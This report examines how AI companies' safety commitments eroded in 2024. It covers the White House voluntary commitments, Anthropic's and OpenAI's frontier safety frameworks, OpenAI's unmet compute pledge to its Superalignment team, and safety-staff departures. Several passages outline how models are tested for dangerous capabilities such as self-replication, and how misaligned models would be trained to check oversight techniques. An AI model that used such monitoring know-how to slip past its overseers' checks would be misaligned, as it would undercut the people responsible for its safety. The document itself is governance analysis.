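# The weakening of frontier AI developers' safety commitments in 2024

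## What developers had promised by early 2024, and when US policy turned

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In 2023 the leading ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and guard them against theft. Some also promised to hold a model back if it proved too risky. Safety commitments are promises like these about resources, testing, limits or oversight. In 2024 developers broke some of them, loosened others, and lost staff who were supposed to carry them out. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Among other developers, some commitments were strengthened and others weakened.

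In January 2025 a new US administration revoked the main federal order on AI safety and made American dominance in AI the goal of its policy. Companies have loosened their commitments since, but the policy change cannot explain any weakening in 2024, unless developers were acting on what they expected the government to do.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden hosted seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet from that day survives in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024, which makes sixteen by the count of Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

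The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the companies' eight commitments in full. They agreed to "red-team" their models, or attack them on purpose to find out what harm they could do, with attention to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and models' ability to copy themselves. They also agreed to share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments were to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what new models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

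The detailed terms narrowed these commitments considerably. Those about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore keep releasing models that the commitments didn't cover. As Wang and colleagues note, the White House changed the threshold for the September signatories to each company's own best model. This closed the gap for those companies.

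There was also no penalty for breaking a commitment, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. The closest thing to a penalty was indirect. A law firm's briefing, Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), raised the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act against a company that broke a public promise.

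Wang and colleagues assessed whether the companies had kept the eight commitments by splitting them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scoring all sixteen companies on each, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). The average was 53.3%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13.3%. Scores were lowest for protection of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and the average was about 17% (the results section of the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure).

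The evidence behind these scores ends three weeks before federal policy changed course, so they describe the industry under the old policy. A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof, and a company may have excellent security that it prefers not to describe. Nobody ran the same exercise on the companies in 2023, so the scores do not show whether things were getting better or worse.

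### How a frontier safety framework works

The White House commitments were short and general. A frontier safety framework is more specific. It is a developer's written policy linking dangerous capabilities in a model to the safeguards the developer must have in place. Developers have these frameworks because they do not know in advance what a new model will be able to do. In a statement for the UK's AI safety summit in late 2023, Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which each new model might have some new and dangerous power. It credited the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, with the original idea for such policies, and described itself as the first major AI company to publish one.

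Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2, meaning that they showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were not likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds half the time on a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication.

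Each level requires two sets of safeguards. Containment measures must be ready before Anthropic trains the model. At ASL-3, they are mostly meant to prevent theft of the model, which criminal groups should be unlikely to achieve and even a state should find expensive. Deployment measures must be ready before anyone uses the model, including Anthropic's own staff. At ASL-3, one requirement is that leading experts fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model after many hours of trying.

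It is hard to notice in time that a model is nearing a dangerous level of capability, so Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" and also every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a model would have needed without any improvements in training technique, so it rises with better training methods as well as with more computing power. Anthropic designed the tests so that a model would fail them before it reached the dangerous level, with a margin that it aimed to set at a sixfold increase in effective compute. A model that only just passed one test could grow at most fourfold before the next, so it should still be below the dangerous level when it failed.

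Under Anthropic's policy, if a test suggests that a model is close to the next level and the containment measures are ready, the company applies them and continues training. If they are not ready, it stops training and investigates. If it concludes that the test was too cautious, it writes a better one and amends the policy before resuming. If the model is close to the next level, training stays paused until the safeguards exist. Anthropic also undertook to plan its finances so that it could afford such a pause, a demanding promise for a company competing with richer rivals.

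OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The framework uses four categories of risk instead of a single scale. They are cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI rates a model low, medium, high or critical in each. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is rated high if it can find and demonstrate valuable attacks on well-defended systems without human help.

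OpenAI scores each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. With safeguards, a model must score medium or below to be released, and high or below to be developed further. By the time a model scores high without safeguards, OpenAI must have hardened its defences against theft. OpenAI promised to run the tests as often as needed, including whenever effective compute more than doubled, so on paper it tests sooner than Anthropic does.

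The framework is also unusually clear about who decides. A Preparedness team runs the tests and writes a monthly report. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the team's case and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, which the board of directors can reverse. OpenAI specified that the advisory group has no power to "filibuster", since the leadership may decide without it.

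Both companies set their own thresholds, graded their own models and could rewrite the rules. Anthropic's board had to approve any change, after consultation with a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company had to publish the change before acting on it. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being close to causing a global catastrophe with AI. OpenAI promised audits by independent third parties, but its own advisory group, leadership or board would decide how often. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked the document more than he had expected to, but found it vague in several places and dependent on OpenAI honouring its spirit. I think his assessment fits both policies, which were fairly detailed but required the public to trust the companies.

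### Four ways a commitment can erode

A commitment can weaken in several ways, and each leaves different evidence behind.

The most visible form of weakening is a new version of a company's policy that demands less, which anyone can show by comparing the two dated versions. For example, the beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. In the second version, from April 2025, OpenAI committed not to deploy a model with high capability until the associated risks were "sufficiently minimized". This replaced a stated ceiling with a judgement about what is sufficient. The difference is easy to exaggerate, since OpenAI's own staff also awarded the old scores. The change also came after the federal turn, so it illustrates weaker text but isn't evidence about 2024.

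Non-performance means that a company leaves the text of a commitment unchanged but does not do what it promised. Showing this requires comparing the promise with the company's conduct, which is difficult when the promise is vague. A year after the White House signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, excluded problems with the models themselves. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, counted this among repeated failures to meet the commitments, but conceded that the wording was loose enough for such a bounty arguably to comply. Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of 2024, gave OpenAI full credit on bounties.

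Transformer also reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves, a capability the commitments specifically mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-replication. Either company could also have argued that its models fell outside the scope clause because they were not ahead of the industry frontier.

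Lost capacity is harder to see from outside. A company may still intend to keep its promise after losing the people, money or computing power to do so. Under OpenAI's framework, the Preparedness team runs the tests and writes the monthly reports. If half of that team left and nobody replaced them, the policy's text would stay the same. Good evidence would be headcounts, budgets, records of computing time, or consistent accounts from people who worked there. A resignation on its own proves little, because companies hire replacements. Published material doesn't help much either. Wang and colleagues found that only two companies, Google and Inflection, could document a trust and safety team with real resources or authority. OpenAI, which ranked first overall, could not. The best-known case of disputed capacity in 2024 concerns the computing power that OpenAI had promised to its Superalignment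 team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

Finally, a commitment can become unenforceable. Its wording and the staff may both remain while the people who could have held the company to it lose the power to do so, or the information they need. Evidence of this appears in contracts, company charters and laws. For example, the federal government revoked its AI order in 2025, which, according to CIO Dive, ended a requirement for AI companies to submit their safety tests to the government. Companies could still share their results voluntarily. Enforcement can also fail inside a company. OpenAI's board has the power to reverse a release decision, but this is an effective check only if the board is willing to defy the chief executive.

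### When federal policy changed

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their commitments. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) summarizes it as directing the federal government to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. The order also dealt with privacy, discrimination and jobs, and unlike the companies' July commitments, it was not voluntary. It stayed in force for nearly fifteen months, through all of 2024.

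Donald Trump won the presidential election on 5 November 2024 and took office on 20 January 2025. Developers then had eleven weeks to plan for a different government, and a company that expected him to win could have started sooner. Loosening a commitment in November or December 2024 is therefore weaker evidence of a trend independent of the change in government than loosening one in May.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the first day of his second term. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it as one of 78 rescissions. The stated reasons concern diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, and AI appears only in the title of the revoked order.

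Trump gave his reasoning on AI three days later in Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

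The revocation was part of the first order, on 20 January, as Trump's letter to Congress of March 2025 shows. Accounts often attribute it to the second order, Order 14179. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's summary, does so, and Trump himself cited Order 14179 in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) when he described revoking his predecessor's policy. The plan he had asked for appeared in July 2025 as America's AI Action Plan. McDermott lists its three pillars as faster innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. One stated goal is to remove "red tape and onerous regulation".

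Neither January 2025 order released a company from its promises. The frameworks were the developers' own, and Wang and colleagues point out that the White House commitments survived the revocation. By their terms, those commitments were to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, and revoking an executive order did not bring that regulation closer. But the companies no longer had a legal duty to report, or a government that wanted them to keep their commitments.

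The government later partly reversed course. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of a model called Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit software flaws. This alarmed officials in Washington, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary scheme for testing new models. Some of its tasks resemble those in the order he had revoked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, though it does not require a licence or government clearance before release.

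## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its promised computing power

On 5 July 2023, sixteen days before the White House signing, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up the Superalignment team to lead the work. Within eleven months, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it. People familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to the promised computing power. All of this happened months before the 2024 presidential election.

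### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) starts with a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training models. People judge a model's answers, and the company trains the model to produce answers that they prefer. This works only while the judges can tell a good answer from a bad one, which they may not be able to do with a system much smarter than they are. OpenAI expected that such a "superintelligence" could arrive within the decade. It wrote that nobody had a way of controlling one, and that the result could be human extinction.

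OpenAI's plan was to build an AI system about as good as a human researcher at alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. It would then run this system on a huge scale and have it solve the harder problem. The team had three jobs to do first:

- Find a training method for tasks that people cannot easily evaluate. This meant using AI systems to help judge other AI systems, and studying how a model carries over what it learns from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones.
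- Check the resulting model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
- Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the team's techniques caught them.

Doing this takes a lot of computing power, or compute, which in practice means access to GPUs, the specialized chips used to train and run AI models. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It aimed to solve the core technical problems within those four years.

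Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, ran the project with Jan Leike, who already led the company's alignment research. Sutskever made it his main research focus. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said at the time that most of the earlier alignment team had joined. He also said that the promised 20% was "not a small amount".

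OpenAI also said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer, so ordinary product safety was not supposed to count toward the 20%.

### How much computing power that was

The words "secured to date" limit the promise to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding anything it acquired later. The promised amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company grew. Press coverage was sometimes unclear about this. The South China Morning Post, for example, described the pledge as 20 per cent of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include future purchases.

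Although the amount was fixed, outsiders could not convert the 20% into a number of chips because the announcement did not include a total. "Secured" could also include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

The schedule was also unclear, even to the team. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never explained how it would count the 20%. The promise might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk of the total in the fourth.

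The table shows how much these readings differ, using an invented example in which OpenAI has 100,000 chips in the first year and doubles the number every year. It gives the number of chips the team would get under each reading, with the team's share of OpenAI's chips that year in brackets. The last row is in chip-years (one chip running for one year).

| | OpenAI's chips | 20% each year | 5% each year | 1% for three years, then 17% |
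|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100,000 | 20,000 (20%) | 5,000 (5%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Year 2 | 200,000 | 20,000 (10%) | 5,000 (2.5%) | 1,000 (0.5%) |
| Year 3 | 400,000 | 20,000 (5%) | 5,000 (1.25%) | 1,000 (0.25%) |
| Year 4 | 800,000 | 20,000 (2.5%) | 5,000 (0.6%) | 17,000 (2.1%) |
| All four years | 1,500,000 | 80,000 (5.3%) | 20,000 (1.3%) | 20,000 (1.3%) |

The reading most favorable to the team gives it four times as much computing power as either of the other two. Under those two, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while giving the team just over 1% of its computing power. The wording allows this, although it is probably not what most people who heard "20%" in 2023 had in mind.

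### What the team produced

The team had about 25 members when it ended. Its best-known result was a December 2023 paper on what it called weak-to-strong generalization. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can't test that yet, but they can have a small model supervise a larger one and see whether the larger model learns what they intended or just copies the small model's mistakes. Kahn describes the experiments as successful in getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. The result is encouraging, but success with two existing models doesn't prove that people could supervise a superintelligence in the same way.

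The team therefore had enough computing power to do some real research, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

### May 2024

By the spring of 2024, the team had effectively lost Sutskever, one of its leaders. He had voted in November 2023 to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and soon said that he regretted it. After returning that month, Altman wrote that the company was discussing with Sutskever how he could continue his work there, but Sutskever never went back to work. According to some reports, he ran the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said that he had no access to its research after Thanksgiving. This left Leike in charge for nearly six months.

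On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI after almost a decade, as Fortune (2024) reported that day. He called the company's progress "nothing short of miraculous". More than a year later, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he described a breakdown of trust inside the company but said that in the end he left because he had "a big new vision", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. He had announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, on 19 June 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he founded it with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, formerly of Apple, and that its only product was to be a safe superintelligence. Sutskever's exit is therefore poor evidence about the team's compute, since he had stopped working with the team months earlier and had other reasons to leave.

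Leike's exit is better evidence because he explained his reasons publicly. He announced his resignation within hours of Sutskever's, and on 17 May he wrote in a series of posts that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. He said the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that its research was getting harder to do.

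In a short post quoted by The Blaze, a conservative news site, Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and promised a longer response within days. OpenAI meanwhile told the remaining members of Superalignment that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, jointly gave the longer response. They thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and world-class security, and they argued that empirical understanding would help guide future work. Kahn reads this as a shift in emphasis from theories about controlling future models to testing the models OpenAI was then developing. In the passages he quotes, Altman and Brockman do not mention the 20%.

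### Whether the team got its compute

Kahn published his article on 21 May, a week after Sutskever's announcement. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that OpenAI had never given the team the promised computing power.

The sources said that OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter and that Superalignment's was far below the promised level. Between budgets, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra GPU time for new projects, but the sources said management routinely refused Superalignment's repeated requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

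All of the sources agreed that the Superalignment team never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. That total excludes the computing power OpenAI added later, so the company's growth cannot explain the shortfall.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said that it got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and one said that it had been there from the start. These accounts are compatible, but they point to different causes. If the problem arose mainly after November, the likely reason is that the team lost Sutskever's influence, since the sources said he was the only member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its compute. If the shortage began in July, OpenAI was failing to deliver even while Sutskever, its chief scientist, was running the project. In both accounts, the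 public promise seems to have depended on one executive's influence.

This account may not be fully reliable. The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or equity they had already earned, and some may have been angry about how the team ended. Nearly every AI research team wants more chips than it has, and a company that is short of chips will normally refuse some requests for more. Leike, who spoke under his own name, made the milder claim that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, which can happen even to a team with a generous budget.

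However, the sources agreed on the main fact while disagreeing about the timing, which makes a rehearsed story less likely. OpenAI also had an easy way to rebut them, by saying how much compute the team had received or how it was counting the 20%. It did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, and did not immediately respond to Quartz, which covered his findings. If OpenAI had good numbers, it would have had a strong reason to publish them that week, though its silence doesn't prove that the sources were right.

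In 2026, a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI provided a more precise figure. According to Tech Brew, the magazine found that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. If that figure counts chips, the team's share of computing power was even lower, because older chips are less powerful. The investigation drew on internal memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former safety lead at OpenAI. Amodei's notes cannot be the source of the figure, because he was already running Anthropic when OpenAI made the pledge.

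A share of 1% to 2% is far below the 20% that the most generous reading requires in the first year. It is also below the 5% of the even schedule, although rapid growth in OpenAI's total could close some of that gap. It fits the third schedule, in which the team would get very little compute at first and most of it in the fourth year. To argue from that schedule that it was not yet behind, OpenAI would have needed a plan to give the team far more compute later, but it dissolved the team in the first year.

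### Whether other teams took over the work

The wording of the pledge gives OpenAI a better defence. OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and never said all of it would go to one team. It called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. When it broke up the team, it kept the remaining staff, who could have continued their research elsewhere in the company. If other teams used a lot of compute on the same problem, OpenAI might have come closer to its promise than the team's budget suggests.

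Kahn's sources cannot rule this out, because they were describing the compute Superalignment received. Ruling it out would require OpenAI's internal records of how much compute each alignment project used after July 2023.

Still, there are reasons to doubt it. The approach that Altman and Brockman described in May 2024 centred on testing models under development, and OpenAI had said that the pledge would be in addition to similar work. Such testing is hard to separate from superalignment research, since the 2023 plan also involved experiments on existing models, and a test of a new model could teach researchers something about controlling later ones. But if all safety testing counts towards the promise, the promise loses most of its meaning, because OpenAI would have had to do much of that testing anyway.

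It is also strange that management kept refusing extra compute to the team that OpenAI had called its main bet. A company might do that if it had lost confidence in the team's approach and was spending heavily on the problem elsewhere. OpenAI could have said so, but its public statements that year were much more general. In August 2024, after further departures, a spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

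By 2026 OpenAI seemed to have trouble identifying the work. According to Tech Brew, when the New Yorker asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a similar disaster, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". One representative's reply is weak evidence about what researchers are doing, but if a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute had moved to a successor programme, the company should have been able to name it.

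Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, but the jurors did not have to decide whether the company had kept its promise about compute, because the suit was about whether it had abandoned its charitable mission. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI in 2024, testified about the company's safety teams. According to Piedmont Exedra, she described Superalignment as a team focused on keeping AI aligned with human values and under human control. The jury sided with OpenAI on 18 May after less than two hours, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

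In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring was adding about 20% to its compute costs, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This monitoring covers AI systems that already exist, so it should not count toward the 20% pledged in 2023, which was for research into controlling much smarter ones. It does show that OpenAI is willing to spend a large amount of compute on safety when it considers the need urgent.

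Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how one reads the pledge, which was vaguely worded. If it meant, as an ordinary reading suggests, that the team could use a fifth of the 2023 compute, the evidence of a breach is strong, though it rests mostly on anonymous accounts. The loss of capacity is much harder to dispute, because by the end of May 2024 OpenAI no longer had the team, its two senior leaders, or its public claim on the company's resources.

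The four years run until July 2027. OpenAI has far more computing power today than in 2023, so delivering the full amount now would take only a small share of its chips, but it would have to find other researchers to use them.

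## Departures of safety staff and the reasons they gave

Sutskever and Leike were the most senior safety staff to leave OpenAI in 2024. Many others also left, most of whom worked on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition Saunders (2024) quoted to the US Senate in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* after leaving the company.

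The table lists ten people who left and one whom OpenAI moved to other work. Where they explained themselves, it gives their own reasons.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Technical staff, Superalignment | February 2024 | Lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AGI arrived |
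| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Researcher, Superalignment | April 2024 | Dismissed, reportedly for leaking; he disputes the reason |
| Pavel Izmailov | Researcher | April 2024 | Reportedly dismissed with Aschenbrenner; no account of his own known |
| Gretchen Krueger | Policy researcher | 14 May 2024 | Concerns about decision-making, accountability and transparency, among others |
| Aleksander Madry | Head of the Preparedness team | July 2024 | None known; moved to other research and stayed at OpenAI |
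| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Limits on publishing, a wish for independence, and a sense that he had done much of what he came to do |
| Lilian Weng | Vice president of research and safety | November 2024 | Wanted to do something new |
| Richard Ngo | Governance researcher | November 2024 | Found it harder to trust that his work would benefit the world; no single main reason |
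| Rosie Campbell | Policy researcher | November 2024 | Saw no place for her work after the AGI Readiness team closed |
| Steven Adler | Safety lead | Late 2024, announced January 2025 | Alarm at the race to build AGI |

Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* names several other safety-focused employees who left, including Cullen O'Keefe, Carroll Wainwright and Ryan Lowe, but gives no reasons for their exits.

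### Lost confidence in the company

Saunders and Kokotajlo made the most direct complaints. Saunders told senators in September 2024 that he resigned because he had "lost faith that by themselves they would make responsible decisions about AGI", as TechTarget reported. He thought the pressure to release products quickly affected the whole industry and that governments therefore had to act.

Kokotajlo said he quit OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low*). He told Goldman (2024), in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that his doubts began before the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023 and that he regretted not leaving sooner. He also refused to sign a departure agreement that would have limited his freedom to criticise the company.

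He also described a plan from 2022 that he thought OpenAI had betrayed. Under the plan, companies would study the long-term risks of AGI and make voluntary commitments about what to do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Lawmakers would then use the results as a template for regulation. In August 2024 OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047, a California bill meant to impose safety requirements on the most powerful models. Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to the bill's sponsor that the company's complaints did "not seem in good faith". Both men had left by April, so OpenAI's opposition to the bill cannot have been why either resigned, but the 2022 plan explains why they had expected voluntary commitments to lead to binding ones.

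Krueger resigned from OpenAI on 14 May, a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving, and said that she had decided independently, according to Business Insider. She shared their concerns and added others about OpenAI's day-to-day practices, including documentation and policy enforcement, and about effects on inequality and the environment.

Ngo's reasons were more mixed. He told colleagues that unanswered questions about the previous twelve months had made it harder for him to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long term. Headlines about his exit led with this remark, but he also wrote that there was "no single main driver" of his decision, as DatacenterDynamics reported, and that he had really enjoyed his time at the company.

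Adler directed his criticism at the whole industry. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he had led safety work on product launches and on more speculative long-term systems. In his public post he called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" and said that no lab had solved alignment. He argued that even a lab that wanted to be careful faces rivals who can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster. He did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a particular promise.

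Distrust of a company's leaders is a separate complaint from weak written safety policies, and an employee can have either one without the other. Of the eleven who left, only Saunders and Kokotajlo gave distrust of OpenAI as their main reason. Three others, Krueger, Ngo and Campbell, criticised the company to varying degrees.

### Limits on publishing and a wish for independence

Brundage gave the fullest explanation of anyone on the list. He had been at OpenAI for more than six years and had advised its executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he lacked time for research he thought important, and that OpenAI's high profile made it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He considered some publishing restrictions reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's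 rules, but he wrote that the restrictions had "become too much" for him.

He also thought people were right to be suspicious of policy ideas from someone with a financial stake in the industry, and wanted to be more independent. Finally, he had already told the executives and the board what he thought the company needed to do. He would not say which of these reasons mattered most.

Kokotajlo's account of publishing was much harsher. He told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI risks, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Both men said that publishing had become difficult, but they disagreed about how justified the restrictions were. Brundage had helped to write the restrictions, so he was better placed to know why they existed, but he was still employed at OpenAI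 when he wrote his explanation and hoped to publish another paper with the company.

Campbell had worked closely with Brundage. She told colleagues in a message that, now that he had left and the AGI Readiness team had ended, she could pursue the company's mission more effectively from outside. She praised OpenAI for supporting unusual research, such as work on whether AI systems might be sentient, but could no longer see a place for it there. She had also been "unsettled by some of the shifts" of the past year. Her stated reason is the one most closely tied to a loss of capacity, because the company had closed the team that did her kind of work.

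### Disputed dismissals and silent exits

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). In June, he gave his side to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that he had shared a document of ideas about safety and security with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He connected his dismissal to an earlier memo in which he warned board members that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. OpenAI has said that his concerns did not lead to his departure.

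The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Saunders later partly supported Aschenbrenner's warning, testifying that for long periods OpenAI had weaknesses that would have let employees bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. But the warning could be correct even if OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner for another reason. Companies also have good reasons to restrict what employees share outside, even though safety researchers can benefit from outside comments. Izmailov's case is even less clear, because press reports described his dismissal as part of the same affair, but Transformer lists him only as having left.

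Weng's departure and Madry's reassignment should not count as protests. Weng did not publicly complain about safety when she announced that she was leaving, and Madry stayed at the company. His reassignment still mattered because he had led the team that tested models before release, but it is not evidence that the team got weaker.

A departure without a public explanation does not show why the person left. Some silent departures from OpenAI may have been protests by people who feared the consequences of speaking, since the company's departure agreements restricted criticism until May 2024. A person who left silently could equally have been tired, had a better offer or disliked their manager.

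The change of US administration explains less about these departures than their dates suggest. Weng, Ngo and Campbell announced their exits after the presidential election of 5 November 2024, but none of them mentioned the incoming government, and the events that troubled Ngo went back to November 2023. Adler announced his departure on 27 January 2025, a week after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, but he had left in late 2024, so he was not responding to the revocation.

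### The estimate that nearly half had left

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. These figures cover people working to keep future AGI systems from causing catastrophic harm, and exclude many who worked on making existing products safe. He said the departures had not been coordinated and described them as "people sort of individually giving up".

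Goldman named eight of the people who had left: John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, and the researchers Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Adding Sutskever, Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo would bring the total to twelve, close to the fourteen implied by Kokotajlo's figures. But Goldman did not report whether Kokotajlo counted those four, and Kokotajlo did not publish a list of the original thirty, so outsiders cannot check who belonged to the group. Someone who moved from AGI safety to ordinary product safety, for example, could be counted as having left or as having stayed.

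Kokotajlo was also a critic of OpenAI and had left four months before he gave the estimate. He could name colleagues he knew, but said he could not explain all of the resignations. He suspected that the others shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it.

OpenAI did not initially respond to a request for comment. A day after publication, Goldman added a statement in which a spokesperson defended the company's record and its "scientific approach to addressing risk". The spokesperson agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and promised to keep engaging with governments and others, and did not dispute the estimate or offer another figure.

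Some prominent researchers would question whether the loss mattered. Goldman cites Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among those who thought in 2024 that the focus on AI's threat to humanity was overblown and that AGI was still decades away. If they were right, OpenAI might have been sensible to put its resources into other problems. But the company had publicly promised to work on this one, and it needed to keep the people who could fulfil that promise, whether or not the promise was wise.

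### What the turnover can show

The number of departures means little without the size of the group they came from. In November 2023, most OpenAI employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return. Sherwood News asked Live Data Technologies, a firm that tracks employment, how many of the 702 signatories had since changed employers. By September 2024, only 41 had left, about 6%.

If AGI safety staff had left at the same rate, about two of the thirty would have gone. Kokotajlo's figures imply fourteen, or 47%.

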